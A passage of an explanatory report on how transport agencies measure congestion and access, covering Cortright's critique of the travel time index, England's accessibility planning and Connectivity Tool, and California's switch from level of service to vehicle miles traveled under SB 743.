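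The wider road may still have been useful, because the people who make the added trips presumably benefit from them. But in the model, that benefit is small if ρ is exactly 1 and speed depends only on how full the lanes are. A trip then eventually takes as long as it did before, so drivers who were already on the road gain nothing lasting. The new drivers could have made their trips just as quickly before and chose not to, so they can't value those trips much above the time and money they take. In a 2009 version of the paper, Duranton and Turner estimated that a city's total demand for driving is very elastic, meaning that a small fall in the cost of driving brings a lot more of it, which is consistent with a small benefit. The benefits are larger in the years before the lanes fill up, and also if ρ is below 1, because some of the extra speed then lasts.

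People who move to the area may gain in other ways. Duranton and Turner cite their own earlier estimate that 10% more road raises a metropolitan area's population by about 2% over 20 years. The newcomers presumably prefer the area to wherever they left, and jobs and shops probably follow them. An access score, unlike a delay figure, would include those new destinations. But if the destinations stay the same and speeds return to their old level, the access score does too, and the added trips improve neither measure.

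### The travel time index

Delay has also become a way of ranking cities. The Texas Transportation Institute's *Urban Mobility Report* does this with a travel time index:

Index = peak travel time ÷ free-flow travel time = 1 + delay ÷ free-flow travel time

A trip that takes 20 minutes on open roads and 25 minutes at peak times has an index of 1.25. According to Brookings' *Everything you know about traffic may be wrong*, the study makes the front page of regional newspapers almost every year, and Brookings had often used the index in its own work.

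Cortright (2010), in *Driven Apart*, a report for the organisation CEOs for Cities, objected that the index rewards long trips. The index divides by free-flow time, so the same delay looks smaller on a longer trip. Cortright illustrated this with the institute's data for two cities.

| | Chicago | Charlotte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average distance at peak times | 13.5 miles (21.7 km) | 19.0 miles (30.6 km) |
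| Free-flow travel time | 22.8 minutes | 38.4 minutes |
| Delay | 9.8 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| Total travel time | 32.6 minutes | 48.0 minutes |
| Travel time index | 1.43 | 1.25 |

Drivers in the two cities lose almost the same time to congestion, and those in Charlotte spend 15 minutes longer on the road, yet Charlotte has the better index. In Portland, Oregon, the index and travel time moved in opposite directions. Between 1982 and 2007 the index worsened from 1.07 to 1.29, while Cortright calculates that the average peak traveller's daily time on the road fell from 54 minutes to 43 because trips became shorter. These figures imply that delay rose from about 3.5 minutes to nearly 10, so the index correctly showed that congestion had grown, but it was a poor guide to how long people spent on the road each day.

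The Reason Foundation's *Texas Transportation Institute Knows how to Measure Congestion* defends the index. It puts the average one-way journey to work at 25.2 minutes in Charlotte and 31.0 in Chicago, the reverse of Cortright's order, but gives no source. The two comparisons may not cover the same trips, because Cortright's is about driving at peak times and an average for all commuters would include Chicago's many train passengers. The Reason Foundation also suspects that Cortright's estimates of trip length depend on unproven assumptions. His table gives this some support, because it implies a free-flow speed of only 30 miles per hour in Charlotte and about 36 in Chicago, which is odd given that Charlotte is more spread out. If Charlotte's speed matched Chicago's, about two-fifths of the 15-minute gap between the cities would disappear. The facts about the two cities are therefore uncertain,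 but the objection to the formula does not depend on them. Adding free-flow time to any trip with a fixed delay lowers the index.

Tim Lomax, one of the researchers behind the index, debated Cortright in 2011. According to Human Transit's *that influential texas “urban mobility report”*, an account by a transport blogger in the audience, Lomax replied that the institute stressed the index less than it once had, and showed a table of how often each year's report mentioned it. The institute, now called the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, also publishes yearly delay per commuter. According to its glossary, this measure reflects the length of each trip as well as congestion per mile, which answers part of the objection. But yearly delay still leaves out free-flow time, where Cortright's two cities differ most.

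Other critics complained in 2015 that the report ignored people who don't drive. Transportation for America's *New traffic congestion report raises more questions than it answers* (2015) quotes Lomax telling a reporter that "they have some good points", but that the institute lacked good data on public transport and walking and so "concentrated on where we have the data". The committee that designed the LOS grades in 1965 gave much the same reason for leaving out comfort, safety and cost.

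Some of Cortright's criticisms no longer apply. In 2010 he complained that the institute estimated speeds from traffic volumes, using a curve its researchers fitted by "visual inspection". The institute now uses detailed speed data from the company INRIX. It still publishes the index, which was 1.26 nationally in 2024.

In their 2025 edition, Schrank and colleagues added a first chapter on access, meant to complement the older measures, not replace them. It uses records of car trips to estimate how much of an urban area people actually reach within 30 minutes, rather than how much they could reach. The average is 25.3% in Denver and 3.8% in New York. The measure counts land area, regardless of what is there. Travellers in Chicago and Minneapolis both reach roughly 140 square miles, although that area presumably contains more jobs and shops in Chicago. Schrank and colleagues call the measures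 "policy neutral", since a low figure could mean that people are stuck or that everything they need is close by. A city would have to decide what it wanted before using them as a target.

### Speed against proximity

Density brings homes and destinations closer together but slows the traffic between them. In *Does Accessibility Require Density or Speed?*, Levine, Grengs and colleagues (2012) built a gravity score to compare metropolitan areas and split density's effect on the score into a speed part and a proximity part. *Metropolitan Accessibility and Transportation Sustainability*, a report on the same comparison, explains that the result was hard to predict because there are good theoretical reasons to expect slower traffic to cancel out the benefit of being close.

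Traffic can be slower in a denser city without making trips take longer, because distances are shorter. If two cities have the same layout but one is twice as dense, every distance in the denser city is shorter by a factor of √2, or about 29%. Traffic there would have to be more than 29% slower before the same trips took longer.

The more compact metropolitan areas offered more access by car even where their traffic was somewhat slower. Litman (2012), in *Proximity Trumps Mobility*, reports that the study covered about 30 areas and found proximity about ten times as influential as speed. That ratio depends on how the analyst puts speed and distance on a common scale, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the number. The direction is still striking, because one would expect density to be less favourable to access by car than to access by other modes.

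The comparison matters for the choice of metric because a congestion index covers only speed. A planner who ranked these areas by delay would tend to put the compact ones near the bottom, though their drivers could reach more. The comparison is weaker as advice to any one city, because compact areas differ from spread-out ones in age, size and history, and a city that allows more flats today will not turn into one that grew up dense. A new block of flats might slow traffic before any shops or employers followed.

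### Does access help people find work?

An access score could pass all these tests and still measure something that makes little difference to people's lives. Researchers have mostly checked this by studying employment, on the theory that someone who can reach more jobs should find one sooner.

Comparing employment in places with good and poor access can give a misleading estimate of how access affects employment, because people choose where to live. Somebody with a secure job can afford a flat near a good railway line, so work may lead to access instead of the other way round. The comparison can also understate the effect of access. If cheap housing is concentrated in old city centres with many buses, good access will go together with unemployment even if the buses help people find work.

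Andersson, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) reduced the problem in *Job Displacement and the Duration of Joblessness* by following lower-income American workers who had lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. The reason for a mass layoff probably has little to do with any one worker, and these workers had presumably chosen their homes while still employed. The researchers used administrative records linking workers to employers to measure how long each person was out of work. They gave each person an access score based on travel times and a model of how that person was likely to travel, so neighbours could have different scores.

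Andersson and colleagues reported in a 2014 version of their study that, across nine metropolitan areas, workers with better access spent significantly less time without a job. In a 2011 draft, they described the effect as "statistically significant, but modest". They also found in that draft that having many rivals for the same jobs modestly lengthened the search, which supports the access formulas that correct for competition. The findings for particular groups are less stable, since the workers most sensitive to access were older workers, Hispanic workers and people laid off from manufacturing in the 2011 draft, but Black, female and older workers in the 2014 version.

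Studying laid-off workers controls for why people are looking for work, but not fully for why they live where they do. Workers who settle near many employers may also search harder for jobs. Andersson and colleagues adjusted for demographic and neighbourhood characteristics, but this corrects only for differences that were recorded.

*Does better job accessibility help people gain employment?* (Bastiaanssen, Johnson and Lucas, 2022) examined the link between access to jobs by public transport and people's chances of being employed in Great Britain. *Improved transit access boosts employment rates* (Jain, 2021) reports that the study calculated access from timetables and found a strong correlation, especially for people with low incomes or no car. This pattern gives some reason to think that access itself affects employment. Bus services should matter most to people who cannot drive, and people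 with little money are least able to choose a well-connected address, so choice of home should distort the comparison less for them.

In their study of the Netherlands, *The relationship between individual employment probabilities and accessibility to matching jobs*, Bastiaanssen, Johnson and Lucas counted only jobs that matched the person. This measure is closer to what a jobseeker needs, but it requires data on both workers and vacancies or posts.

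*Does transport help people to gain employment?* (Bastiaanssen, Johnson and Lucas, 2020), a systematic review of the wider literature, found that most of the evidence links better transport with employment, but that this evidence is "not conclusive or consistent". A reasonable reading is that access helps some people find work, particularly people without cars, and that the average effect is small.

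### From a useful score to a useful target

None of these studies examined an agency that changed its metric. The employment studies cover only what happens once jobs are within reach. The road studies give good reason to doubt that widening highways will meet a delay target, but they do not compare that target with an access target.

The link between access and work could also weaken once agencies pursue access. If roads often still score well on access, as Martens expects, an agency could raise its average score with a faster road that mostly helps people who already have cars. People who depend on public transport would gain little, though the British evidence suggests that their employment is the most closely linked to access. The agency would have improved a score that predicts employment without helping many people into work. A developer who tuned an AI system to a benchmark could likewise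 raise its score without helping users much, even if scores on that benchmark had matched users' success across earlier systems.

Measuring access by bus, or setting a minimum level of access for everyone as Martens proposes, would reduce this risk. To find out whether planners would then build anything different, researchers would need a record of what agencies decided before and after a change of metric.

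## England's accessibility planning and its later national score

England has tried twice to make access an official part of transport planning. In 2004 the Department for Transport told local authorities to write strategies for improving it, and in 2025 it launched a score from 0 to 100 for every 100-metre square of England and Wales. Researchers have evaluated the first attempt. The second is too recent to evaluate, but developers and councils are already arguing over its scores at planning inquiries.

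### From social exclusion to a planning duty

England's accessibility planning grew out of social policy. In 2003 the Social Exclusion Unit, a government body that worked on severe disadvantage, published *Making the Connections*. *Accessibility Planning Policy*, an evaluation for the Department for Transport (Kilby and Smith, 2012), summarises the report's evidence that lack of transport was a barrier to work for 40% of jobseekers, and that transport problems had put a quarter of young people off applying for a job at least once in a year. The unit listed five barriers to reaching jobs and services: the availability and physical accessibility of transport, its cost, the location of services, worries about safety, and people's reluctance to travel far from home.

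Lucas, who co-wrote the 2003 report, explains in *A critical assessment of accessibility planning for social inclusion* how the unit expected its remedy, "accessibility planning", to work. Residents of a poor neighbourhood and the people who ran its services would identify what was hard to reach. Officials would check whether public transport went there, and would then negotiate. A bus company might change a route, an employer might move its shifts, or a surgery might open later. A local action plan would deal with any remaining problems. Lucas and the other authors knew little about academic measures of access, and their method hardly needed them.

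The policy changed when the Department for Transport took it over. The unit had wanted neighbourhood partnerships to lead the work, but a review found that many were already struggling with their existing duties. Local transport authorities led it instead, and some then had to deal with twenty or more partnerships each. The department also preferred a more technical method. It commissioned mapping software called Accession, which calculates journey times to services, and issued it free to all local authorities in 2006. Eight authorities had tested the planning process for eleven months from June 2003, but without the software, which was not ready in time.

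Authorities had to include an accessibility strategy in their transport plans for 2006 to 2011. The department's guidance had five steps: assess access across the whole area, look more closely at priority places and groups, compare options, carry out an action plan and monitor the results. From 2008, some areas also agreed targets with central government for access to services or jobs without a car. For a short time, future funding was to depend on meeting these targets.

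### What authorities did

Kilby and Smith reviewed all the strategies and then studied nine authorities. They interviewed about 60 officials and staff of partner agencies, and 96 users of 15 local projects. The projects were of five kinds, with three of each: travel training, scooter hire for people starting work or training, on-demand buses, community transport for older and disabled people, and mobile services such as a travelling post office. Each authority had to have at least two suitable projects, so the nine were probably more active than most. During the selection, Kilby and Smith found that many strategies had not been fully carried out.

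The interviewers estimated each project's effect by asking users what they would have done without it, taking into account other local services and each person's income, family and transport. Some scooter users could take jobs they could not have reached before. Adults with learning disabilities got to college and learned to make other trips alone. The mobile services made less difference, mainly because their users had other ways to get what they needed. This method can show that a project helped someone, but it cannot measure the size of the effect, and Kilby and Smith describe their findings as potential impacts. They had planned a second round of interviews to see whether the benefits lasted, but spending cuts ended the study early. By then, only ten of the 15 projects survived in any form.

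The policy's contribution to this is even harder to determine. Ten of the 15 projects came up while authorities were preparing their strategies, but eight of those were older than the policy. Authorities added two more new ventures to their strategies later, and the other three projects were never in a strategy. At most four projects were therefore both new and part of a strategy, and authorities might have started some of those anyway. The best evidence of an effect comes from one new venture, where the transport authority used the policy to convince another agency that access was partly its responsibility, and the agency paid for the project.

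Officers in the nine authorities did think the policy had improved their planning by giving them a clearer process, better evidence for their schemes and a reason to consult other organisations. They disagreed about whom it was for. Some wanted better buses and cycle routes for everyone, while others doubted that general improvements would reach the people with the least access, which is close to Martens's objection to raising the average. One officer pointed out that persuading drivers to leave their cars at home doesn't help people without cars.

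None of the 15 projects was a road or a housing development, and a planned study of new bus services did not go ahead. The evaluation therefore provides no evidence that accessibility strategies changed which roads or buildings authorities approved. It does show that the measure missed some of the work. Accession calculated access from ordinary public transport journey times, and Kilby and Smith report that practitioners wanted it to take better account of community and on-demand transport. Travel training was among the projects that changed users' lives most, but it would not have changed a map of journey times.

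### Why the effort faded

After the change of government in 2010, ministers abolished the local agreements that contained the access targets, and the department stopped formally assessing transport plans. It also had to cut its annual budget by £1.5 billion. A parliamentary committee reported that over 70% of local authorities had moved quickly to reduce funding for subsidised buses.

The policy had been weak even before the cuts. Lucas notes that central government never provided extra money for the action plans, and that outside London the authorities had no say over the routes, timetables or fares of most buses. They had even less influence over where a hospital or jobcentre opened. The department had written guidance for health, education and employment agencies, but Kilby and Smith found that it had often not reached their staff. A senior official in one authority complained that public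 agencies kept opening facilities that were "totally inaccessible" and expected transport planners to fix the problem afterwards. Where planning went well, it often depended on one committed person, and could slow when that person changed jobs.

Lucas and several other academics put much of the blame on the mapping. Officers who found it difficult to work with residents and unfamiliar agencies went back to desk-based analysis, and in many places, according to the transport researcher John Preston, the resulting maps went unused. Kilby and Smith are less critical. Their interviewees mostly found Accession useful but slow to run, though one authority learned more from its existing community and economic plans. Lucas knew the policy from the inside but also had an interest in the version the department rejected. The lack of money and power seems a better explanation than the software, because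 a more sensitive map would still not have let an authority reroute a bus. An AI company's evaluation team would be in a similar position if it measured what users achieved but could not delay a release.

Few authorities kept a record of results. Monitoring was usually ad hoc, and Kilby and Smith found no authority that collected data from its projects in a standard way. Some authorities monitored only public transport availability and journey times, particularly when they needed figures for their access targets. They therefore used the figures that were easiest to produce as evidence of success, even where those figures did not measure what the projects did.

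### How the Connectivity Tool calculates a score

The department continued to measure access, but in a simpler way. It published journey times to eight kinds of service for most years from 2014 to 2019, then replaced the series with a new measure called connectivity. In *Launching the Connectivity Tool*, the transport secretary, Alexander (2025), told Parliament that planners had lacked a clear way to measure whether a location was "sustainable" in transport terms. The department opened the tool to public bodies in June 2025 and to everyone that December.

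The Department for Transport's *Transport connectivity metric* (2025) describes the method. The software finds the quickest route from the centre of a square to every destination within 60 minutes, separately for walking, cycling, public transport and driving. The metric covers 31 types of destination, including primary schools, pharmacies, pubs, post boxes, jobs and the homes of people one might visit.

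The software then reduces the value of each destination according to travel time, as a gravity measure does. The department set the reductions by fitting S-shaped curves to about 2.5 million trips from the National Travel Survey, with separate curves for each purpose, mode and time of day. In the department's example, a destination five minutes away keeps 90% of its value and one about 23 minutes away keeps 30%. For the same travel times, the exponential discount that Levine used for car trips to work in Ann Arbor would leave 52% and 5%.

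Each additional destination of the same type adds less to the score than the one before. The added value falls faster for pharmacies than for restaurants, where people benefit from variety. Through its own research and consultation with local authorities, the department chose a number for each type that controls how fast the value falls. The numbers are 0.25 for pharmacies, 0.5 for supermarkets, 5 for hospitals and 7 for restaurants, with higher numbers meaning a slower fall. Jobs and homes, by contrast, add nothing until a person can reach the equivalent of 100, and above that the score rises with the natural logarithm of the total.

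Finally, the software combines the results, weighting them mostly by how often people make each kind of trip, and rescales them so that the best square in England and Wales scores 100. The department says that a place with a score of 50 is "half as 'connected'" as the best one, which is easy to misread because the scoring uses logarithms. On the simplest reading of the rule for jobs, a place with access to 1,000,000 jobs, after the reductions for travel time, gets ln(1,000,000 ÷ 100), or 9.2. A place with access to one-hundredth as many jobs, 10,000, gets 4.6, which is half the score.

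### The judgements inside the number

The overall score leaves out driving and weights public transport at about 52%, walking at 40% and cycling at 8%. Users can look up a separate driving score, but the Department for Transport's *Applying Connectivity Tool* tells them not to base policies or decisions on it.

Including driving in the overall score would make remote places look much less disadvantaged, because most places are fairly well connected by car. Walpole (2026), in *Department for Transport Connectivity Tool*, reproduced the department's tables for a planning inquiry. They compare census areas with similar populations. For driving, the area at the 10th percentile scores 74.6 and the median area scores 86.2. Their overall counterparts are 38.9 and 66.8.

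Leaving out car travel makes sense if the aim is to find places where people can manage without a car, but the resulting score measures only access without a car. A faster road cannot raise the overall score unless bus timetables also become faster. This avoids the result Martens predicted, that roads would often score well, though perhaps only through the kind of adjustment he warned against. The department does at least state the exclusion openly and give its reason, which is to represent sustainable travel.

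Other assumptions are less visible on the map. According to the Department for Transport's *Understand The Data*, the model treats every bus and train as punctual and never full, so places with unreliable services look better connected than they are. It also assumes that people leave home without checking the timetable, which makes places with frequent services look better connected. The travel survey covers 2011 to 2020, so the curves miss any change in habits since the pandemic. The department deliberately uses the same curves everywhere, because if it used local habits, a town where few people take the bus would appear to gain little from a better service. But the national curves are still based on trips that people actually made, so somebody who travelled only as far as the bus went, or as far as they could afford, counts as unwilling to go further.

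The score also leaves out much of what worried the Social Exclusion Unit in 2003. It covers the availability of transport and the location of services, but not fares, safety, step-free access or the difficulties of particular groups. If an authority halved its bus fares or put lights along a cycle path, its score would stay the same. Alexander hopes the tool will help direct investment to "underserved communities", but it can identify them only by their location and the quality of their timetables.

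Users can add an imaginary bus route or rail stop and see how the score changes, but they cannot yet add new buildings. *The value of connectivity* (Challen, 2026), an article for the Chartered Institution of Highways and Transportation, reports that the department is working on this. The score of an empty field therefore does not count the shop or school that a developer plans to build there. It also does not show how new homes would affect access for the rest of the area, which Levine's elasticity measures.

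### From "experimental" to "fit-for-purpose"

*More guidance issued by DfT for its connectivity measurement tool* (Stonham, October 2025) reported the Department for Transport's warning that the tool's data were "experimental statistics" and should "not be used by themselves for policy or decision-making". Once the tool was open to the public, the department's guidance described it as rigorously tested, "fit-for-purpose" and ready for use in real decisions.

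The two statements are compatible if "ready" means ready to be one piece of evidence among several. The department's July 2026 guidance supports this reading, since it says that a score is not a final judgement on whether a site is suitable. The change of tone is still considerable, and the department justifies it mainly by saying that it tested the tool with over 40 local authorities and other users. Such testing is good evidence that planners can work with the tool but weaker evidence of construct validity, which would require checking whether people in places with higher scores find it easier to reach what they need.

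### Arguing over a score

According to the department's account in Challen's article, by August 2026 people were using the tool for planning applications and to choose which sites to allocate for building. The department said they found it especially helpful for a first look at a site. Two planning cases show how the numbers can cause problems later.

The first concerned a site at Langho in Lancashire with a score of 50. The developer's expert called this "an average level in national terms". The council's expert used the department's percentile table to argue that only about 20% of areas were worse connected, and the developer's expert objected that most squares are rural. The planning inspector asked them to agree on what the score meant. They concluded that the site was better connected than about 20% of the population and about 90% of the land, as Blair and Carter's *Note on the interpretation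 of the Connectivity Tool Overall Score of 50* explains. The two figures differ because few people live on most of the land, so both experts had been partly right.

In the second case, at Carpenders Park in Hertfordshire, the experts disagreed about the score itself. The applicants' expert reported 63, measured at the site entrance. Walpole, working for another party to the inquiry, reported 53, measured at the centre of the site. In July 2026, the department published tables for comparing a place with others of a similar type, from large conurbations to isolated hamlets. The site was in a large conurbation, where 90% of areas score at least 64.1, so Walpole argued that it was in the bottom 10% on either figure. On the same day, the consultancy i-Transport's *Carpenders Park* (2026) responded to the new guidance, stressing that planners should use the score alongside local evidence.

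The new tables settled the argument about 53 and 63 in this case only because of the site's category. The table below shows roughly how many areas would score lower than the site under four comparisons.

| Compared with | Score of 53 | Score of 63 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All of England and Wales | 20–30% | 30–40% |
| Large conurbations | under 10% | under 10% |
| Other cities and towns | 10–20% | 30–40% |
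| Rural towns and their fringes | 60–70% | over 90% |

A site on the edge of a city could move from the bottom of one group to the top of another if the boundary between the groups shifted. Comparing a site with similar places is useful for choosing among sites within a region. It is less helpful for deciding whether future residents will need a car, since a village with a good score may still have only one bus every two hours.

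Inspectors can also decide about access without a score. In July 2026, an inspector allowed 14 homes in a village near Swindon after treating access as one of two main issues (Faulkner, 2026, *Appeal Decision*). The inspector's reasoning on location cites no connectivity score and covers things the tool leaves out, such as whether schoolchildren would cycle along a main road and whether the subsidised bus to Swindon would keep running. The overall score also ignores short drives, but the inspector, who found that residents would make most journeys by car, counted it in the scheme's favour that the nearest towns were only 1.9 and 2.5 miles away.

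### What planning policy now requires

The Department for Transport's *The DfT Connectivity Tool*, a set of slides for a workshop in September 2024, said that the tool's effectiveness would depend on the policy framework behind it. Ministers published that framework on 17 August 2026, according to the UK government's *Creating a clear, rules-based planning system* (2026). It was a new National Planning Policy Framework, the main statement of planning policy for England.

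Slater and Carr, transport planners at the consultancy Pegasus Group, write that under the new framework councils and developers should use the tool, alongside other relevant evidence, when they assess and select sites. The framework also drops a passage recognising that the scope for sustainable transport varies between town and country. Faulkner had relied on that passage to accept the limited bus service near Swindon, so a similar case might now have a different outcome.

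The framework sets no minimum connectivity score, but it does say that councils should support development in principle if it is of a suitable scale and within about 800 metres of a well-connected railway station. This rule is close to the nearest-station measure that Miller considers too crude to use alone. The Developer's *NPPF why building homes near rail stations isn't always a quick win*, a comment on the earlier draft, objected that some places have frequent buses and no trains, and called the draft's use of the connectivity tool a missed opportunity. The Walk Wheel Cycle Trust (2026) wanted connectivity scores to replace the distinction between sites inside and outside existing settlements, since some sites just beyond a boundary are close to everything people need.

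The new policy still gives traffic a stronger role than access. Slater and Carr report that councils should refuse a development that would have "a severe adverse impact on the transport network" or an unacceptable effect on road safety. A low connectivity score can count against a site but does not trigger a refusal in the same way. England has added a measure of access to its planning decisions but kept the traffic test.

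## California's replacement of traffic delay with miles driven

Unlike England, California replaced the traffic delay test in one powerful law, the California Environmental Quality Act, with vehicle miles traveled (VMT). VMT measures how much people drive, not how many jobs or shops they can reach, so California replaced one vehicle measure with another. The case is still useful because the state told more than 500 cities and counties to stop treating delay as an environmental harm, and researchers have since asked many of them how they responded.

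### Delay as environmental damage

The 1970 Act requires public agencies to study the environmental harm a project might do before they approve it. *Can We Align VMT and LOS Analysis and Mitigation?* (Barbour, Volker and Kaeppelin, 2024) describes the procedure. The agency that issues the permit, usually a city or county, compares each forecast harm with a "threshold of significance", which it can generally choose itself. If the project stays below every threshold, a short declaration is enough. If changes to the plans would bring the project below the thresholds, the agency can require them. Otherwise the agency must prepare a full environmental impact report, and the developer normally pays for it and for any feasible remedies.

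Opponents can also sue. If a court finds a fault in the review, it can stop the whole project until the agency fixes the fault, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 45* (2026), an official guide for voters. The choice of threshold therefore affects how long a project takes and how vulnerable it is to lawsuits.

For nearly 50 years, agencies counted traffic delay among these harms and mostly measured it by level of service (LOS). If a building pushed a junction below the city's chosen LOS grade, agencies considered that a significant environmental impact, and the usual remedies were new signals, turning lanes and wider roads.

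Judging projects by traffic delay was hardest on infill, building on leftover or underused land inside a town, where junctions are already busy. San Francisco's planners also complained of a "last-in" bias. Where decades of growth had brought a junction close to its limit, the next developer to add a few cars had to deal with a queue caused almost entirely by existing traffic.

Most of San Francisco is already built up, so the remedies for poor LOS were often impossible there. Residents also used LOS in court to obstruct the city's policy of putting public transport first. Lawsuits held up its cycling plan, and rapid bus routes had similar difficulties in environmental review. A bus lane takes road space from cars, so under a delay standard it could count as environmental damage.

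### From the 2013 law to the 2020 deadline

Senate Bill 743 (SB 743), which Governor Jerry Brown signed in 2013, removed delay from the Act's list of environmental impacts and told the state's planning office to recommend a better measure. The U.S. Department of Transportation records a first draft of the rules in August 2014, a second in January 2016 and a plan to finish by late 2017, but the state did not adopt them until December 2018. It gave agencies until 1 July 2020 to comply. A few cities had already switched to miles driven. San Francisco did so as part of a wider programme it adopted between 2015 and 2017, and Streetsblog California's *San Jose Becomes Fourth California City to Adopt VMT as Metric* (2018) reported San Jose's change in March 2018.

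The planning office suggested a two-step method. An agency first screens out projects unlikely to add much driving, such as small developments, affordable housing, local shops, sites near major transit stops, and homes or offices in areas where a map shows people drive little. It then forecasts VMT for the remaining projects. For new homes, VMT per resident should be at least 15% below the city or regional average. For offices, VMT per worker should be 15% below the average. For shops, any net increase in the area's total driving is significant. Agencies may set other thresholds, but many copy these because they are easier to defend in court.

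Suppose the average resident of a region drives 20 miles a day, which makes the threshold 17 miles. Suppose also that two developments would each house 200 people.

| | Downtown block | Houses at the edge of town |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast driving per resident | 12 miles a day | 26 miles a day |
| Total | 2,400 miles a day | 5,200 miles a day |
| Total allowed by the threshold | 3,400 miles a day | 3,400 miles a day |
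| Reduction needed | none | 1,800 miles a day (35%) |

Under LOS, the downtown block would have been the more likely of the two to need remedies. A planner surveyed by Barbour and colleagues described the same reversal, saying that downtown projects now pass and projects at the edge do not, whereas "under LOS it was opposite".

### Why the state chose miles

According to CalMatters' *AB 2059* (2026), a page that tracks a later amendment, the Act required the new criteria to promote lower greenhouse gas emissions, transport networks for more than cars, and a mix of land uses. The planning office could recommend any of several metrics, including VMT. A measure of access might have served the second and third aims at least as well as VMT.

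VMT fits the first aim much better, because most cars burn fuel for every mile they travel. It also suits the Act, which is about damage to the environment. Extra driving is easy to present as environmental damage, while a home far from any shop is mainly a problem for the people who live in it. VMT was also practical, since agencies could estimate it by building on the techniques they already used for LOS, often with a spreadsheet or a map. Volker, Kaylor and Lee surveyed 77 local planners in 2018 for *A New Metric in Town* and found that most considered VMT an appropriate measure of transport's environmental effects.

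A building site that does well on VMT will often do well on access too, because people who live near many destinations tend to make shorter trips. Levine's downtown tower in Ann Arbor would probably do well on both. The two measures conflict when people change how much they travel. If a clinic opens in a district that had none, patients who used to go without treatment may start driving to it, so VMT rises along with access. If fuel becomes too expensive for poor households, VMT falls because they can reach fewer places. The rule for shops has a similar weakness. If a new shop draws customers from further away because it is better than the old ones, it increases driving and fails the test, even though its customers prefer it.

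### Most cities kept LOS as well

SB 743 removed delay only from environmental review. Cities and counties could still require LOS studies under their general plans, which set local development policy. *The Role of Level of Service in Post-SB 743 California* (Caltrans, 2024) explains that Caltrans, the state transport department, commissioned Barbour and colleagues to find out what role LOS still had.

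An online questionnaire went to the planning directors of 482 cities and 57 counties in spring 2024. Seventy-six cities and 18 counties replied, or 17% of those contacted. Large and dense cities, where VMT rules are easiest to meet, were over-represented.

Of the 94 localities, 65% had adopted a VMT threshold and another 16% were working on one. But 83% still required LOS studies outside the Act before issuing a permit, and 73% said their LOS methods were similar to those they had used before. Most (79%) said they had not relaxed their LOS standards since the switch, and 76% had no plans to. In an earlier study, *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects*, Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy (2023) found even less change, with every jurisdiction that described its practice still using LOS outside the Act.

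Developers in most places have to satisfy metrics for both traffic delay and miles driven. The planning directors compared the cost of satisfying both with what developers paid before the law, when they had to satisfy only the delay metric, level of service (LOS).

| Cost compared with before SB 743 | VMT studies | VMT remedies | Studies and remedies for both VMT and LOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
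| Much lower | 22% | 35% | 9% |
| Slightly lower | 20% | 11% | 6% |
| About the same | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Slightly higher | 22% | 14% | 40% |
| Much higher | 14% | 21% | 26% |
| Number of localities that answered | 64 | 57 | 65 |

About two-thirds of respondents thought that VMT alone cost developers no more than LOS had, and a similar share thought that using both cost more. Much of the increase seems to come from keeping the old metric alongside the new one. An AI company that adds a study of what users achieve, but still bases release decisions on the old test scores, would probably see a similar increase in costs.

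These are planners' impressions of costs that other people pay, and about a third of the directors did not answer. The pattern across cities is plausible, though. Directors in denser cities tended to report lower combined costs, and in a regression on 54 cities, those in poorer and less Democratic cities reported higher costs.

Compared with LOS, 42% of the directors expected fewer projects to have significant transport impacts under the new metric, 43% expected more and 16% expected no change. Directors in poorer, less dense and less Democratic cities were more likely to expect an increase. One rural respondent put 90 to 95% of the county in a high-VMT zone, so hardly anything there could pass, and another said that even the middle of town failed the screening for offices. The metric has little influence on where in a city or county projects are built if nearly all of them pass or nearly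 all fail. It probably has the most influence in places with both a dense centre and room to grow at the edge.

### Reasons for keeping delay

LOS goals remain in the general plans of 90% of the localities. Barbour and colleagues asked what the goals were for, allowing more than one answer, and 65% of respondents chose mobility, such as traffic speed, 57% chose safety at junctions and 32% chose safety for emergency vehicles. Some complained that VMT leaves out problems they still have to solve. One wrote that VMT studies make it easy to overlook queues and safety, and that developers then argue they don't need to do anything more.

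The complaint is fair about queues, because an engineer cannot use a forecast of miles driven per resident to judge whether a turning lane is long enough. Safety is a weaker reason for keeping LOS, because a junction with little delay can still be dangerous. A city worried about crashes would do better to study them directly.

Impact fees also give cities a reason to keep LOS, even if their planners prefer VMT. More than two-thirds of the localities charge developers an impact fee for transport, and state law requires them to show a reasonable connection between the fee and the effects of new building. Of the localities with such a fee, 62% use LOS to show this connection and 14% use VMT. A city that dropped LOS would have to commission a new study to justify its fee.

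Forty percent of respondents said that remedies for delay and remedies for miles driven sometimes conflict. Wider roads are the clearest case, since they may reduce delay but induce more driving. One planner described requiring large developments to widen roads for the sake of LOS, then analysing the extra driving in the environmental report and mitigating it as far as feasible. The other 60% reported no conflict, and many thought that better walking and cycling routes, mixed-use zoning and looser parking requirements helped with both.

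The 83% figure understates how much changed, because an LOS study outside the Act can be far smaller. A planner from one large city told Volker, Hosseinzade and Handy that the city now typically looked only at the junctions next to a project, whereas a study under the Act would have covered about 30. More importantly, opponents can no longer use delay to argue that an environmental review is inadequate. In urban areas, one of their interviewees said, "SB 743 is what you make of it". A city that wants infill can now approve it after a brief look at traffic, but one that wants to make growth difficult can still use LOS to do so.

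### Did new homes go to different places?

The survey recorded what planners expected. *Environmental Policies from Ambition to Action*, a doctoral dissertation (Hosseinzade, 2025), compares residential projects that San Jose permitted before and after the city put SB 743 into practice, which comes closer to testing whether decisions changed. Permits shifted towards low-VMT areas, and Hosseinzade takes this as evidence that the policy influenced where development went.

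The law's supporters hoped for this shift, but comparing San Jose with its own past cannot show how much of it the law caused. The city combined the new metric with other planning and transport policies that also favoured dense areas. In the same period, the state made housing easier to approve, starting with a law in 2017, and the pandemic changed where people wanted to live. San Jose also switched to the new metric in early 2018, so a comparison that divided the data at the state's 2020 deadline would count two years of the new rules as "before".

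Some builders may also have moved to other cities. Two planners in Barbour and colleagues' survey thought developers might avoid places where VMT remedies would be expensive. Several others said land prices, zoning and buyers' taste for detached houses mattered more than environmental review. If San Jose lost houses at its edge to a town further out, its permits would look better while the region's residents drove more. Comparing the early adopters with similar cities that waited until 2020 would give stronger evidence, particularly if the comparison included neighbouring towns.

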